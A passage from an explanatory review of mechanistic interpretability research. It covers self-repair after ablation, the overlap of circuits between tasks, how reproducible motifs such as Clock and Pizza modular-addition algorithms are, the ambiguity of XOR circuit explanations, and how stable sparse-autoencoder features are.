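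Rushing and Nanda connect this to the iterative inference hypothesis, which holds that the residual stream carries an estimate of the final output and that each layer acts to reduce the remaining error. They found some support in heads whose direct effect shrinks when the head's own output is added to its input, as if the correction had already been made. One such head is in layer 21 of GPT-2 medium.

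The hypothesis doesn't fit every motif. Rushing and Nanda report an impression, which they call anecdotal, that networks don't repair the loss of previous-token and induction heads. They suggest that a model may need these basic operations on every prompt and so have dedicated heads for them. If so, induction would be easier to remove than name copying, at least when no other induction heads do the same job.

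### The Hydra effect

*The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) found repair in a much larger model, a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepMind's Chinchilla. On each of 1,209 factual prompts, such as one about which sport Honus Wagner played, the researchers ablated one layer at a time by replacing its output with its output from other prompts.

When researchers ablated attention layer 18 of the Chinchilla model on one prompt, attention layer 20 contributed more to the model's answer than before, while the contributions of other attention layers hardly changed. They called this self-repair the Hydra effect, after the mythical monster that grows new heads to replace any it loses. Wang and colleagues had suspected that repair came from dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network so that it learns to work without them. But Chinchilla was trained without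 dropout, so repair must have at least one other cause.

McGrath and colleagues also found that late MLP layers often lowered the logit of the model's most likely token, which they called erasure. When they ablated an attention layer that promoted this token, the MLP layers lowered its logit by less. This second kind of response reduces the ablation's effect on the logit even though no other part has taken over the ablated layer's job.

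A simplified version of the researchers' toy model shows the difference between the two responses. In this version, one part adds 2 to a logit, and a later part responds to it.

| Later part's response | Logit in the intact network | Logit after ablation |
|---|---|---|
| Erasure | 2 − 2 = 0 | 0 + 0 = 0 |
| Takeover | 2 + 0 = 2 | 0 + 2 = 2 |

In both cases, the ablated part has a direct effect of 2 and a total effect of 0. Under takeover, the network performs the function with or without the part. Under erasure, the direct effect is misleading because the part never contributed to the final logit.

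In the middle layers of the Chinchilla model, takeover by other attention layers and reduced erasure together restored about 70% of the lost logit. Takeover was more important after ablations at earlier layers, and reduced erasure after later ones. At layer 23 of 32, where the size of the response followed the ablated layer's direct effect most closely, nearly all of the response was reduced erasure. The 70% therefore combines both responses and doesn't measure how much of the work other attention layers took over.

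### What causes repair on ordinary text

McGrath and colleagues ablated whole layers on one type of prompt. Rushing and Nanda ablated heads one at a time on general text, using a million tokens for several of their models. They found self-repair in many later-layer heads across different model families and sizes. The repair was incomplete on average and varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes the model became more confident in the correct token after losing a head that had promoted it.

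Averages can hide this variation. If half the tokens show 40% repair and the other half show 100%, the average is 70%, even though removing the head makes no difference on the second half.

**Normalisation.** Rushing and Nanda found repair even for heads in the last layer of models where no other head or MLP layer could respond. The cause was the final layer normalisation, which divides the residual stream by a factor S that grows with the stream's overall size. Ablating a head that agrees with the rest of the stream makes the stream smaller. The network then divides by a smaller factor S′, which amplifies everything that remains:

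Δlogit = (S/S′ − 1) × logit + (S/S′) × ΔDE.

Suppose the correct token has a logit of 15, the ablated head contributed 0.5 of it, and S/S′ is 1.02. The logit then changes by 0.02 × 15 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.21. The rescaling increases the stream by only 2%, but it restores 0.29 of the logit, more than half of the head's direct effect.

The amount of rescaling also depends on the type of ablation, so the ablation itself can cause some of the apparent repair. Rushing and Nanda examined one head in Pythia-160M, a small open model, on the 2% of tokens where its direct effect was greatest. When they replaced the head's output with its output on unrelated text, the scaling factor fell on about 91% of these tokens. It fell on about 99% when they used the head's average output and on all of them when they used zero.

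Ablating a copying head leaves later copy-suppression heads with less to suppress. This is a form of reduced erasure by an attention head.

Rushing and Nanda traced erasure in MLP layers to small sets of neurons. If a head adds 1 to a logit and such a neuron subtracts 0.7, ablating the head can also remove the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3. The neurons involved differ between prompts. For one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten largest contributors to repair on more than 16% of the tokens examined. Removing a fixed handful of neurons along with the head therefore wouldn't prevent this kind of repair.

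| Cause | Reported contribution | Where researchers measured it |
|---|---|---|
| Normalisation | About 30% of a head's direct effect | Tokens with the highest direct effect, averaged across many layers |
| Copy suppression | 39% of self-repair, according to McDougall and colleagues | One narrow task |
| Erasing neurons | The top neuron offset 10% of one head's direct effect in over 40% of cases | Llama-7B, tokens with the highest direct effect |
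| Takeover by other heads | No general figure | Name copying in GPT-2 small |

These figures can't be added up because they measure shares of different things on different texts. Rushing and Nanda describe the normalisation figure in two ways, as about 30% of the direct effect and as up to about 30% of the self-repair. For a head with a direct effect of 2 and self-repair of 1.4, normalisation would account for about 0.6 by the first description and up to about 0.42 by the second. They advise treating the figure as a sign that the mechanism matters, not as a precise estimate.

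### Correction without ablation

Later layers can also undo what earlier ones did in an intact network. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared what different layers write into the residual stream in seven families of open models. In five of them, including Llama 3 and Gemma, layers partly reversed what the previous layer had written. The effect was strongest in the first two-thirds of each model.

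The researchers measured this with cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors in the same direction, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for vectors in opposite directions. Neighbouring layers averaged about −0.2, and some pairs reached −0.4. If two layers write vectors of equal length with a similarity of −0.2, the later one cancels a fifth of what the earlier one wrote. Layers further apart showed no opposition on average.

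When Patrawala and colleagues changed the strength of a layer's output, the next layer adjusted its correction roughly in proportion. Ablating a layer should therefore also remove the correction, which would look like self-repair even if no backup component existed. But the next layer cancelled only some directions and strengthened others. Patrawala and colleagues suggest that layers produce candidate features and that the next layer removes the unsuitable ones. If so, a motif's direct effect at one layer may include features that the next layer would have removed anyway.

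This pattern was not found in GPT-2, so it can't explain that model's backup name movers. Repair therefore covers several mechanisms, which don't all occur in the same models.

### Aiding units

Parts of a network outside the textbook version of a motif can support its function even when nothing has been removed. Musat, Pimentel and colleagues trained small transformers on two-hop induction in *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* (2026). In this task, the text contains pairs such as "A B" and "B C". Given A, the model has to find B and then use it to find C. The models had five attention layers with one head each and no MLP layers.

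The researchers divided each head's weights into simple operations, such as attending to the previous position or matching identical tokens. They then repeatedly removed the operation whose removal increased the model's error least, until removing any more would push the error above a set limit. In one model, seven operations remained. Four were the units that the usual account of induction predicts: one that attends to the previous token, two that match tokens and one that reads out the answer. The researchers called the other three "aiding" units.

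| Version of the model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Full trained model | 93.8% |
| Four canonical and three aiding units | 92.2% |
| Four canonical units only | 59.4% |

The aiding units reduced attention to irrelevant tokens. One of them performed the same matching operation as a canonical unit, but one layer earlier. Musat and colleagues call the improvement from these units marginal in the main text but "much more than a slight refinement" in the appendix. The loss of 33 percentage points without them supports the appendix's description.

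These results also show a problem with removing motifs one head at a time. The heads in layers 3 and 4 each contained a canonical unit and an aiding unit, so ablating either head would remove both kinds of unit. A list of the heads involved would not show which units were canonical and which were aiding. The number of aiding units also varied between models, and a second model trained on the same task needed only one.

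### Heads that serve several tasks

Even if nothing compensates for a missing motif, its parts may serve other functions. Merullo and colleagues measured this overlap in GPT-2 medium by comparing the circuit for identifying indirect objects with the one for naming an object's colour. They counted the most important heads at each stage of the two circuits. Of the 32 heads in at least one circuit, 25 (78%) were in both.

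The remaining seven heads account for the differences between the tasks. Three inhibition heads and a negative name mover were important only in the indirect-object task. In the colour task, three "content gatherer" heads played a similar role to the inhibition heads, but directed the name movers' attention towards certain words instead of away from them. When the researchers stopped these three heads from attending to the question, accuracy fell from 49.6% to 35%, close to guessing among three colours. Doing the same to randomly chosen heads in those layers left accuracy at 49.9%.

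Merullo and colleagues found much less overlap with the circuit that completes "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year. Half of this circuit's 18 components were MLP layers. It shared only three of the 18 (17%) with the circuit for indirect objects and four (22%) with the circuit for colours. These percentages use a different denominator from the 78%. As a share of all the components in either circuit, the overlaps would be only about 7% and 10%.

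A shared vocabulary is more useful when a network reuses motifs across tasks, because a researcher who has identified the copying heads for one task doesn't have to find and check a new set for the next.

The same reuse makes it difficult to remove one task on its own. Of the 32 heads in the two circuits, the indirect-object circuit contains 29 and the colour circuit contains 28. Removing the whole indirect-object circuit would also remove 25 of the 28 heads used for colours. Some of the shared heads have large effects. For example, one copying head supplied 28% of the logit difference in the colour task and was also among the most important copying heads for names.

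Smaller pieces of the circuit may be easier to isolate. The inhibition heads help the model choose the right name in the indirect-object task, but they slightly hinder it in the colour task because they spread their attention over all the colours. Replacing their outputs improved the logit difference in the colour task by around 1–3%. Removing them should therefore harm performance on the indirect-object task but not the colour task, although other tasks could still depend on them.

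Merullo and colleagues repaired the model's performance on the colour task by redirecting these heads and the negative name mover to the wrong colours. This also shows that researchers can control the pieces separately.

| Heads redirected | Accuracy on the colour task |
|---|---|
| None | 49.6% |
| Negative name mover | 78.1% |
| Three inhibition heads | 81.5% |
| All four | 93.7% |

The intervention caused no new mistakes on the colour task. This result doesn't show that the four heads have only one use, because they already had a role in another task.

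### The boundaries of a task

Even for a single task, which parts and connections to remove can depend on the prompts. *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) tested GPT-2 small's indirect-object circuit on altered prompts, including some that mention the indirect object more than once. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* reports that the model reused the circuit but with additional input connections. Removing only the connections found on the original prompts could therefore leave part of the function intact on other prompts.

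Apparent reuse can also be hard to interpret. A more recent paper, *Causal Localization*, found that heads selected on symbolic problems also affected performance on problems in ordinary language, which supports partial reuse. But both sets of problems required a yes-or-no answer, so the tasks might share the process of weighing evidence or only the process of producing that answer. If they share only the latter, removing the heads would disrupt yes-or-no answers in general rather than the reasoning of interest.

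### Shared motifs in recurrent networks

The most encouraging result for separability comes from a recurrent network, whose units feed back into one another over time. In *Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs*, Driscoll, Shenoy and Sussillo (2024) studied networks trained on 15 simple tasks, such as remembering a stimulus or responding to it as quickly as possible. One part of the input specifies which task to perform (*Computation-through-Dynamics Benchmark*), while other parts carry noisy sensory signals.

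These motifs are patterns in how activity changes over time, not arrangements of connections. If h is the list of unit activations and u is a constant input, the network updates its state by the rule

hₜ₊₁ = F(hₜ, u).

A fixed point is a state h* for which h* = F(h*, u), so the network stays there while the input u is constant. If the fixed point is stable, nearby states move towards it. For example, a network can store one of several directions by having a different stable state for each. A dynamical motif is a set of fixed points that together carry out such a computation. Changing u changes the fixed points, so one network can switch between tasks.

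The researchers found that tasks with similar requirements shared motifs. For example, two tasks that needed working memory could use the same motif to store information. The Transmitter's *Neural-network analysis posits how brains build skills* reports that deleting particular clusters of units impaired only the tasks that relied on the motifs in those clusters.

This separates motifs from one another, but not the tasks that share a motif. Suppose five of the 15 tasks use the same memory motif. Deleting its units should impair those five and leave the other ten intact. To remove only one of the five, a researcher would have to find something that only that task uses, or change how that task connects to the shared motif.

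The result may not carry over to language models. The recurrent networks had a short list of known tasks and received an explicit signal for each one. A language model has no such list, so researchers can't check every function that might depend on a motif.

Harm to the colour task in GPT-2 counts as a side effect of removing the motif if the motif is called "indirect object identification", but as a loss of its own function if it is called "copying the selected option". The broader name makes the motif look cleaner without changing anything in the network. The experiment suggests that, to judge damage fairly, researchers would have to say which tasks use the motif before they remove it. Otherwise, they could explain away unexpected damage by broadening the name afterwards.

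### How much repair and damage to allow

Almost no motif in a trained network will be perfectly separable, so a useful test needs limits on both how much of the target function remains after removal and how much other functions suffer. A researcher might require that removal eliminate at least 80% of the target function and lower performance on any unrelated task by no more than 5%. These numbers are arbitrary, but setting them in advance would prevent the researcher from choosing limits that suit the result.

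The two limits can act in opposite directions. Suppose a model has three copying heads and eight possible backups, and removing them has these effects.

| Heads removed | Target function lost | Largest loss on an unrelated task |
|---|---|---|
| Three copying heads | 35% | 2% |
| Three copying heads and eight backups | 90% | 14% |

The smaller set fails because the backups restore too much of the function. Adding the backups to the set doesn't solve this, because they also contribute to other tasks. The motif would be separable only if some set of heads met both limits. A single summary score could hide the problem. On Barez and colleagues' proposed specificity measure, the larger set would score 0.90/(0.90 + 0.14), or about 0.87, if removing it affected only one of the unrelated tasks.

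The choice of comparison tasks matters as much as the limits. In GPT-2 medium, the indirect-object circuit shares few components with the task about years, so checking only that task would make the circuit look much easier to isolate. The colour task is a harder test because, like the indirect-object task, it requires the model to choose among options in the prompt. A convincing test would include similar tasks like this one, along with ordinary text to catch unexpected damage.

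The limits should apply to individual prompts as well as averages, because repair varies so much between prompts. An average may not distinguish removing a function on 80% of prompts from weakening it by 80% on every prompt.

Researchers need to state how they removed the motif and whether the network could rescale its activations afterwards. To reduce artificial repair, Rushing and Nanda suggest holding the normalisation factor fixed, using path patching, or not replacing activations with zeros. Holding the factor fixed helps to show whether other heads or neurons took over. But an engineer who wants to disable a function in a working model must let the factor change, because it will change when people use the model.

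The acceptable amount of repair depends on the purpose. Rushing and Nanda point out that a few heads usually matter far more than the rest, so a head can lose much of its measured effect to repair and still stand out as part of a circuit. A researcher mapping a circuit may therefore be able to tolerate 70% repair, although the map could wrongly include or leave out borderline heads. The same amount of repair would leave most of a dangerous ability in place when someone is trying to remove it.

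## Do other networks and other methods give the same motifs?

Two researchers can agree that a network contains induction heads but disagree about which heads they are. Under the reproducibility test, the motif's type (the computation) has recurred, but its exact boundary (the parts and connections) has not. If only the type recurs, researchers know what to look for in a new network but still have to find the parts and test them.

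Small networks trained on arithmetic give the most precise evidence, because researchers know the correct answer for every input and can train hundreds of copies.

### Clocks and pizzas

In modular addition, the count starts again at zero when it reaches a fixed number p. On a clock, where p is 12, 8 + 6 = 2. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained small transformers to add with p = 59 and found two main algorithms, which they named Clock and Pizza. Both place each number a at a point on a circle,

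E_a = (cos wa, sin wa), where w = 2πk/p

and k is a whole number that determines how far apart neighbouring numbers are.

Clock adds the two angles. This requires multiplication, because cos(w(a + b)) = cos wa · cos wb − sin wa · sin wb, and attention can supply the products. Pizza takes the midpoint between the two points instead:

(E_a + E_b)/2 = cos(w(a − b)/2) · (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2)).

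All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on one line through the centre of the circle. The network only has to find which line the midpoint is on, or which pair of opposite pizza slices it falls in. This requires absolute values, which two ReLU neurons can compute as |x| = max(0, x) + max(0, −x).

The two algorithms give a possible answer c these logits:

Clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c)).

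The extra factor makes Pizza less reliable when a and b are far apart on the circle. On a clock face with k = 1, the factor is 0.87 for 8 and 6 but zero for 1 and 7. The pairs 1 and 7 and 2 and 8 both have their midpoint at the centre of the circle, so the midpoint can't be used to distinguish their sums. With p = 59, no two numbers are exactly opposite, but some are close to it.

Pizza networks compensate by using several circles with different values of k, so a pair that is nearly opposite on one circle can be closer together on another. When Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle in a Pizza network, its accuracy fell to 32.8%. With three circles, its accuracy was 91.4%, while a Clock network with three circles got every answer right.

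The choice of algorithm depended on the architecture. The researchers mixed each head's learned attention pattern M with a constant pattern J:

M′ = αM + (1 − α)J.

Networks with a low α mostly learned Pizza, and those with a high α mostly learned Clock. The switch came at a higher α in wider networks, probably because widening a network strengthens its linear layers more than its attention. Some networks may also combine the two algorithms, using Clock on some circles and Pizza on others.

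These two algorithms don't cover every network. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers and 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers arranged the numbers in nearly perfect circles. Others arranged them along lines or more complicated curves, and Zhong and colleagues left the analysis of those networks to future work.

### One algorithm or two?

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) later questioned whether Clock and Pizza are really different. In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, they argue that both approximate the Chinese remainder theorem, which shows how remainders can identify a number. For example, 11 is the only whole number below 15 that leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3 and 1 when divided by 5.

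The networks use approximate remainders. In a Pizza network, neurons with k = 15 that responded strongly to a number a also responded strongly to a ± 4, because 59/15 is about 3.9. Each group of neurons narrows the answer to a set of roughly evenly spaced numbers, and several groups together narrow it to one number. A Clock network showed the same pattern.

A second reply concerns the neurons' inputs. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, start from the observation that a first-layer neuron's input, before the ReLU, is approximately

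cos(wa + φ₁) + cos(wb + φ₂),

where φ₁ and φ₂ are constants for that neuron. If both equal φ, the input becomes

(cos wa + cos wb) cos φ − (sin wa + sin wb) sin φ.

Every neuron in the group then depends on a and b only through the two sums in brackets, which are twice the coordinates of the Pizza midpoint.

The researchers downloaded the Clock and Pizza networks that Zhong and colleagues had published. In both, just two directions accounted for more than 99% of the variation in the inputs to a group of neurons with the same k, so the Clock network's neurons also seemed to receive the midpoint.

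They then trained hundreds of networks and recorded which pair of numbers activated each neuron most. In both architectures, these were mostly pairs with a close to b, as the formula predicts when φ₁ and φ₂ are equal. The two architectures differed by only about 0.02 on a measure that is zero for identical distributions, although the difference was statistically significant.

Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that Clock is possible in theory but does not arise naturally. Their evidence about first-layer inputs is not enough to show this, because two networks can receive the same kind of input and still process it differently afterwards. Zhong and colleagues had measured the final logits, using a score that is 0 if the distance between a and b fully determines the correct answer's logit and close to 1 if that distance explains almost nothing about it. The Pizza network scored 0.17 and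 the Clock network 0.85.

The networks also look more similar when they are described more abstractly. They differ in how strongly their logits depend on distance, but each combines several periodic clues. At the most abstract level, any two accurate networks match because both add modulo 59. A claim that a motif recurs is therefore informative only if researchers specify what would count as a different motif.

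### Permutations

Modular addition is one example of a group operation. A group is a set of operations that one can combine and undo, such as the 120 ways of rearranging five objects. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, trained networks to predict the result of performing two such operations in succession. They proposed that the networks use representations, which assign a matrix ρ(a) to each operation a so that multiplying matrices corresponds to combining operations. The algorithm has three steps:

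1. Convert the inputs a and b into the matrices ρ(a) and ρ(b).
2. Multiply them to get ρ(ab).
3. Score each possible answer c by the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of ρ(ab)ρ(c)⁻¹.

If c is correct, the last product is the identity matrix, which has the largest possible trace. For modular addition, the matrices are rotations and the trace is 2cos(w(a + b − c)), twice the Clock logit.

A group can have several basic representations, and a network can use any combination of them that is enough to identify the answer. Chughtai and colleagues trained networks of two architectures on seven groups, with four random starts each, and found the algorithm in all of them. But the networks varied in which representations they used, even when they had the same architecture and training data.

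In 50 runs on rearrangements of five objects, networks most often used two representations. One, called "sign", records whether a rearrangement consists of an even or odd number of swaps, and the other, called "standard", uses 4 × 4 matrices. Some networks used other representations or more of them, and networks learned them in different orders. Chughtai and colleagues call this evidence for weak universality but against strong universality. A researcher who had studied one network could predict the family of circuits in the next, but not which members of that family it would contain.

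Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) then disputed the algorithm itself in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*. They recreated the experiment for rearrangements of five and six objects and found a different mechanism. In their account, the network mainly checks where individual objects end up. Suppose the first rearrangement moves an object from place 1 to place m, and the second moves whatever is in place n to place 5. The object ends up in place 5 only if m = n. A neuron can check this by adding a number that encodes m to the negative of the number that encodes n, because the two cancel if the places match.

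A zero output is ambiguous because the ReLU also turns negative sums into zero. A second neuron with the signs reversed resolves the ambiguity. One such check for each of the 25 combinations of starting and final place is enough to identify any rearrangement of five objects.

In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) argue that both teams had overlooked part of the structure. They found that the representation matrices permute a small set of learned vectors. For the standard representation of permutations of five objects, these are five evenly spaced vectors in four dimensions. The representations Chughtai and colleagues described are therefore present, but they act by shuffling a finite set, which is closer to the account of Stander and colleagues. The networks are also approximately equivariant in each of their two inputs,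 although the architecture doesn't require it.

Wu and colleagues tested the explanations by turning them into proofs. They wrote a program that uses an explanation to calculate a guaranteed minimum for the network's accuracy. Running the network on all 14,400 pairs of inputs would give the exact accuracy without any explanation, so a useful explanation has to give a good guarantee in less time. Anything in the weights that departs from the explanation lowers the guarantee.

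With their own explanation, they could guarantee at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks, in a third of the time a full check took. Neither earlier explanation alone gave a useful guarantee. For the other 55% of networks, the explanation may be incomplete, or the program may have overestimated the effect of small deviations.

In this case, three teams analysed nearly identical networks for a task with a complete mathematical description. Stander and colleagues report that they needed extensive effort to find out why their interpretation differed from the first one. Researchers who study language models have no comparable description to check their explanations against.

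### Repeated training of language models

Small differences in training could give two language models the same abilities but different neurons. In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) compared five GPT-2 models trained from different random weights. They calculated the correlation between the activations of every pair of neurons from different models over 100 million tokens. Between 1% and 5% of neurons were universal, meaning that they had counterparts in the other models that consistently activated on the same inputs.

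These neurons usually had clear interpretations and fell into a small number of families. Gurnee and colleagues also examined the neurons' weights and found several recurring roles. Some neurons deactivated attention heads, others made the next-token distribution sharper or flatter, and others raised or lowered the probability of a whole set of tokens.

The remaining neurons may still represent features that recur, because the test only matches individual neurons. If one model has neurons with independent, equally variable activations a and b, and another mixes them as a + b and a − b, as in the earlier example, no neuron in one model correlates above about 0.71 with any neuron in the other. A strict cut-off would class all four as unique to their models. The 1–5% therefore measures how often individual neurons recur, and probably underestimates how often features do.

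A follow-up, *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025), tracked such neurons through the training of five GPT-2 models. They appeared early and became more numerous, especially in deeper layers, and more than 80% remained universal at later stages of training. Ablating them significantly increased the models' prediction error, so they are not just a by-product of similar text passing through similar networks.

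Larger circuits show the difference between a motif's type and its boundary more directly. In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges and colleagues (2024) followed circuits through training and across model sizes. In the indirect-object task, the overall algorithm often stayed the same even when the components changed. Circuits in larger models had more components and were more stable. But even late in training, a circuit's components could change considerably.

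A list of heads from one saved copy of a model can therefore go out of date while the description of their functions remains correct. This supports using small models to generate hypotheses about larger ones, but it gives no reason to expect a particular head in the small model to have one exact counterpart in the large one.

Models can also develop differently even when the broad result is similar. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) maps how a language model responds to different patterns in text, and compares four training runs with different random starts. The large-scale structure of the maps was very similar, but one structure formed differently in two of the runs. The paper studies only one run closely enough to look for causes.

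### Many explanations of XOR

Differences between networks are not the only obstacle to reproducing a motif. The same network can also support several explanations, as Méloux and colleagues showed for XOR. The two ways of computing XOR described earlier agree on all four inputs, but their intermediate steps differ:

| A | B | A OR B | NOT (A AND B) | A AND NOT B | NOT A AND B | XOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
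| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first algorithm combines the third and fourth columns with AND. The second combines the fifth and sixth with OR.

To test an algorithm, researchers choose neurons that might carry one of its intermediate values and use activation patching to replace the neurons' activations with those from another input. Suppose the network receives A = 0 and B = 0, and the replacement activations come from A = 1 and B = 1. If the neurons represent "A OR B", that value changes from 0 to 1 while "NOT (A AND B)" stays at 1, so the first algorithm predicts an output of 1. If the neurons represent "A AND NOT B", that value is 0 for both inputs, so the second algorithm predicts an output of 0. An algorithm passes perfectly if the network's output matches its prediction for every such swap.

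Méloux and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR. From a list of 56 algorithms that the network could in principle implement, they tested two, using every possible choice of neurons and every way of dividing activations into 0 and 1. They found 159 distinct ways to pass the test perfectly, including some for each algorithm.

They also started from circuits instead of algorithms. They listed every subset of the network's neurons and connections that links the inputs to the output, and ran each one on its own. Of these circuits, 85 computed XOR without error. These 85 had an average of about 536 consistent interpretations each as logic gates, or 45,543 in total. The paper's overview diagram gives only 25 unique interpretations, so the exact number is uncertain, but both figures are far greater than one.

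The count of 85 circuits probably overstates the number of different mechanisms. A circuit counted as perfect even if it contained a connection it did not need, so two circuits could differ only by an unnecessary connection. This makes it unclear which parts belong to the motif, but not what type of motif it is. The result for the two algorithms is more serious because it makes the type unclear too.

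Repeating the experiment with other networks showed that ambiguity increases with network size. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000 when the search started from circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when it started from algorithms. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one valid match between an algorithm and a set of neurons, and none had exactly one circuit with one interpretation.

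Training a network on more logic gates at once, up to four, instead reduced the number of explanations, possibly because it left fewer spare neurons. Large language models have far more neurons than these networks but also far more to learn, so it is unclear which effect would dominate.

Méloux and colleagues also studied a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones. Its last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits. If the earlier layers contain at least one valid circuit, the whole network must contain at least 3,209.

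### Can simplicity or stricter tests settle it?

Researchers can't always settle on one explanation by choosing the simplest. For XOR, which algorithm is simpler depends on how they count steps. If every AND, OR and NOT counts as one step, the first algorithm has four steps and the second has five. If negating an input or output doesn't count, both have three. A neuron can often negate a value by using a negative weight, so the second count is at least as reasonable as the first. Méloux and colleagues also report that neither simplicity nor sparsity singled out one explanation in their experiments.

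Stricter causal tests are more promising. The swapping test only examines neurons that the researcher has matched to a step in the algorithm, so an explanation can pass while ignoring other activity. The stricter criteria that Méloux and colleagues discuss would fix this and could eliminate some of the rival explanations. The proofs of Wu and colleagues are similarly strict, because any part of the weights that the explanation gets wrong weakens the guarantee. Their test favoured one explanation over two others that experts had already accepted.

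However, no one has shown that such tests leave only one explanation in general. Proofs of this kind are also much easier for a network with 14,400 possible inputs than for a language model. For now, these tests can narrow the set of explanations, but an explanation that passes may not be the only one that would.

### Faithfulness depends on the ablation

Researchers usually accept a circuit in a language model because it is faithful. But Miller and colleagues (2024) found that the faithfulness of the same circuit can change considerably depending on the ablation method.

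For example, suppose a full model's logit difference between two names is 4.0. If researchers replace everything outside a circuit with its average over similar sentences, the circuit's logit difference is 3.6, or 90% of the full model's. If they use averages over unrelated text, it is only 2.0, or 50%. Averages over similar sentences still carry the information that a name comes next, so the circuit only has to compute which name. With unrelated text, it must also compute that a name comes next.

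The two scores can both be right because the two ablations test the circuit on different tasks. A researcher who used the second ablation might also include the heads that detect the need for a name, and so define a larger circuit around the same motif. Circuits are therefore comparable only if researchers tested them with the same ablation, and we can be more confident in a circuit that scores well under several ablations.

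### Different dictionaries for one network

Researchers who use features instead of heads face a similar problem, because the features they find depend on how they train the auxiliary network. Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on the same model and data, changing only the random starting weights, and the autoencoders found different sets of features. In one case, with about 131,000 features from a layer of Llama 3 8B, only about 30% recurred.

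The features that don't recur aren't necessarily false. Two dictionaries might divide the same information differently, so that one has a feature for dogs while the other has separate features for large and small dogs. A circuit drawn between such features would have different nodes with each dictionary, even though the network was the same. Transcoders are also learned dictionaries, so the nodes of an attribution graph could vary in the same way. Researchers could check this by training several transcoders on the same model and looking for paths that appear with all of them.

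### Features in random networks

Agreement between dictionaries does not prove that a feature is part of a learned computation. Two networks that process the same text could yield similar features from regularities in the text alone. Features therefore need a control, just as counts of wiring motifs need to be compared with counts in randomised graphs.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) ran this control in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, using Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained sparse autoencoders on the ordinary models and on versions whose weights they had replaced with random numbers. For each autoencoder, a language model described 100 features based on text that activated them. The model then tried to use each description to tell correctly marked tokens from incorrectly marked ones.

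The features from random transformers often scored about as well as those from trained ones, especially in the larger models. In a further control, the researchers gave every token a new random vector each time it appeared. The scores then fell almost to chance, so the method does not find interpretable features in everything.

A random transformer can produce such features because it still passes on information about its input. If the word "Tuesday" always starts as the same vector, it leaves a recognisable trace even after random transformations. An autoencoder may assign this trace its own feature, which is easy to label "Tuesday" even though the network has learned nothing about days.

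A different measurement did separate trained models from random ones. Heap and colleagues calculated how widely each feature's activity was spread over different tokens, using the entropy

H = −Σ p_t log p_t,

where p_t is the share of the feature's activity that falls on token t. With logarithms to base 2, a feature that responds to only one token has an entropy of 0, and one that responds equally to eight has an entropy of 3. In trained models, entropy increased with depth, as one would expect if later layers represent more abstract properties. In random models it was generally lower and showed no such increase.

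The study therefore doesn't show that all features from sparse autoencoders are artefacts. Other comparisons have found clearer differences between trained and random transformers. Heap and colleagues note that autoencoders trained on chess games extract much more meaningful structure from trained transformers than from random ones. But a feature that responds to a single word could appear in almost any transformer, so its recurrence is weak evidence of shared motifs. Recurrence is stronger evidence if the feature is abstract, is missing from random networks and has the same causal role in several trained ones.

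### Two methods on one task

Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* compares two methods on the earlier task of completing a date range with a later year. It uses GPT-2 small and the prompt "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17". Hanna, Liu and Variengien analysed this behaviour in 2023 and found MLP neurons that together promote later years and suppress earlier ones. Goodfire's team trained a cross-layer transcoder with 589,824 features on the same model and built an attribution graph for the prompt.

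They selected the features with the strongest influence on the most likely answers. For each feature, they varied the starting year over about 100 prompts and measured how much the feature raised or lowered the logit of every possible final year. This let them compare the features with the neurons from the earlier analysis.

Both methods found parts that promote later years, but the transcoder did so without the series of carefully designed interventions that the first team had needed. Some of its features responded to larger numbers in prices and percentages as well as dates, which suggests that the model uses a more general mechanism for comparing numbers.

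The individual parts matched less well. One of the most influential features mainly promoted years above 60 and hardly depended on the starting year, so it could promote 62 even after 90. Another affected the output only for starting years between 6 and 14, and a third only for 11. These look more like entries in a lookup table than the neurons' broad comparisons. One feature, ranked 14th of 137 in influence, even promoted small numbers. Others promoted even numbers after odd ones, or multiples of five, and had no clear counterpart in the earlier analysis.

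The two methods thus gave the same type of computation but divided it into parts differently. Some of the mismatch may arise because Goodfire selected features on a single prompt, whereas Hanna and colleagues had combined results from many. A feature that matters for 1711 may be irrelevant for 1754. The transcoder also imitates the model imperfectly, with a token accuracy of 59%. Selecting features and neurons on the same set of prompts would show how much of the difference is due to the methods.

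## Can networks be trained or decomposed into clean motifs?

The sharing and overlap in real networks may be necessary for capability, or they may be an accident that different training or better units would remove. Cammarata thinks ordinary networks are already clean, and Arora and colleagues found the neurons in such networks sparse enough to trace circuits directly. Other researchers have tried to produce cleaner motifs by constraining a network during training or splitting up its weights afterwards.

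### Holding most weights at zero

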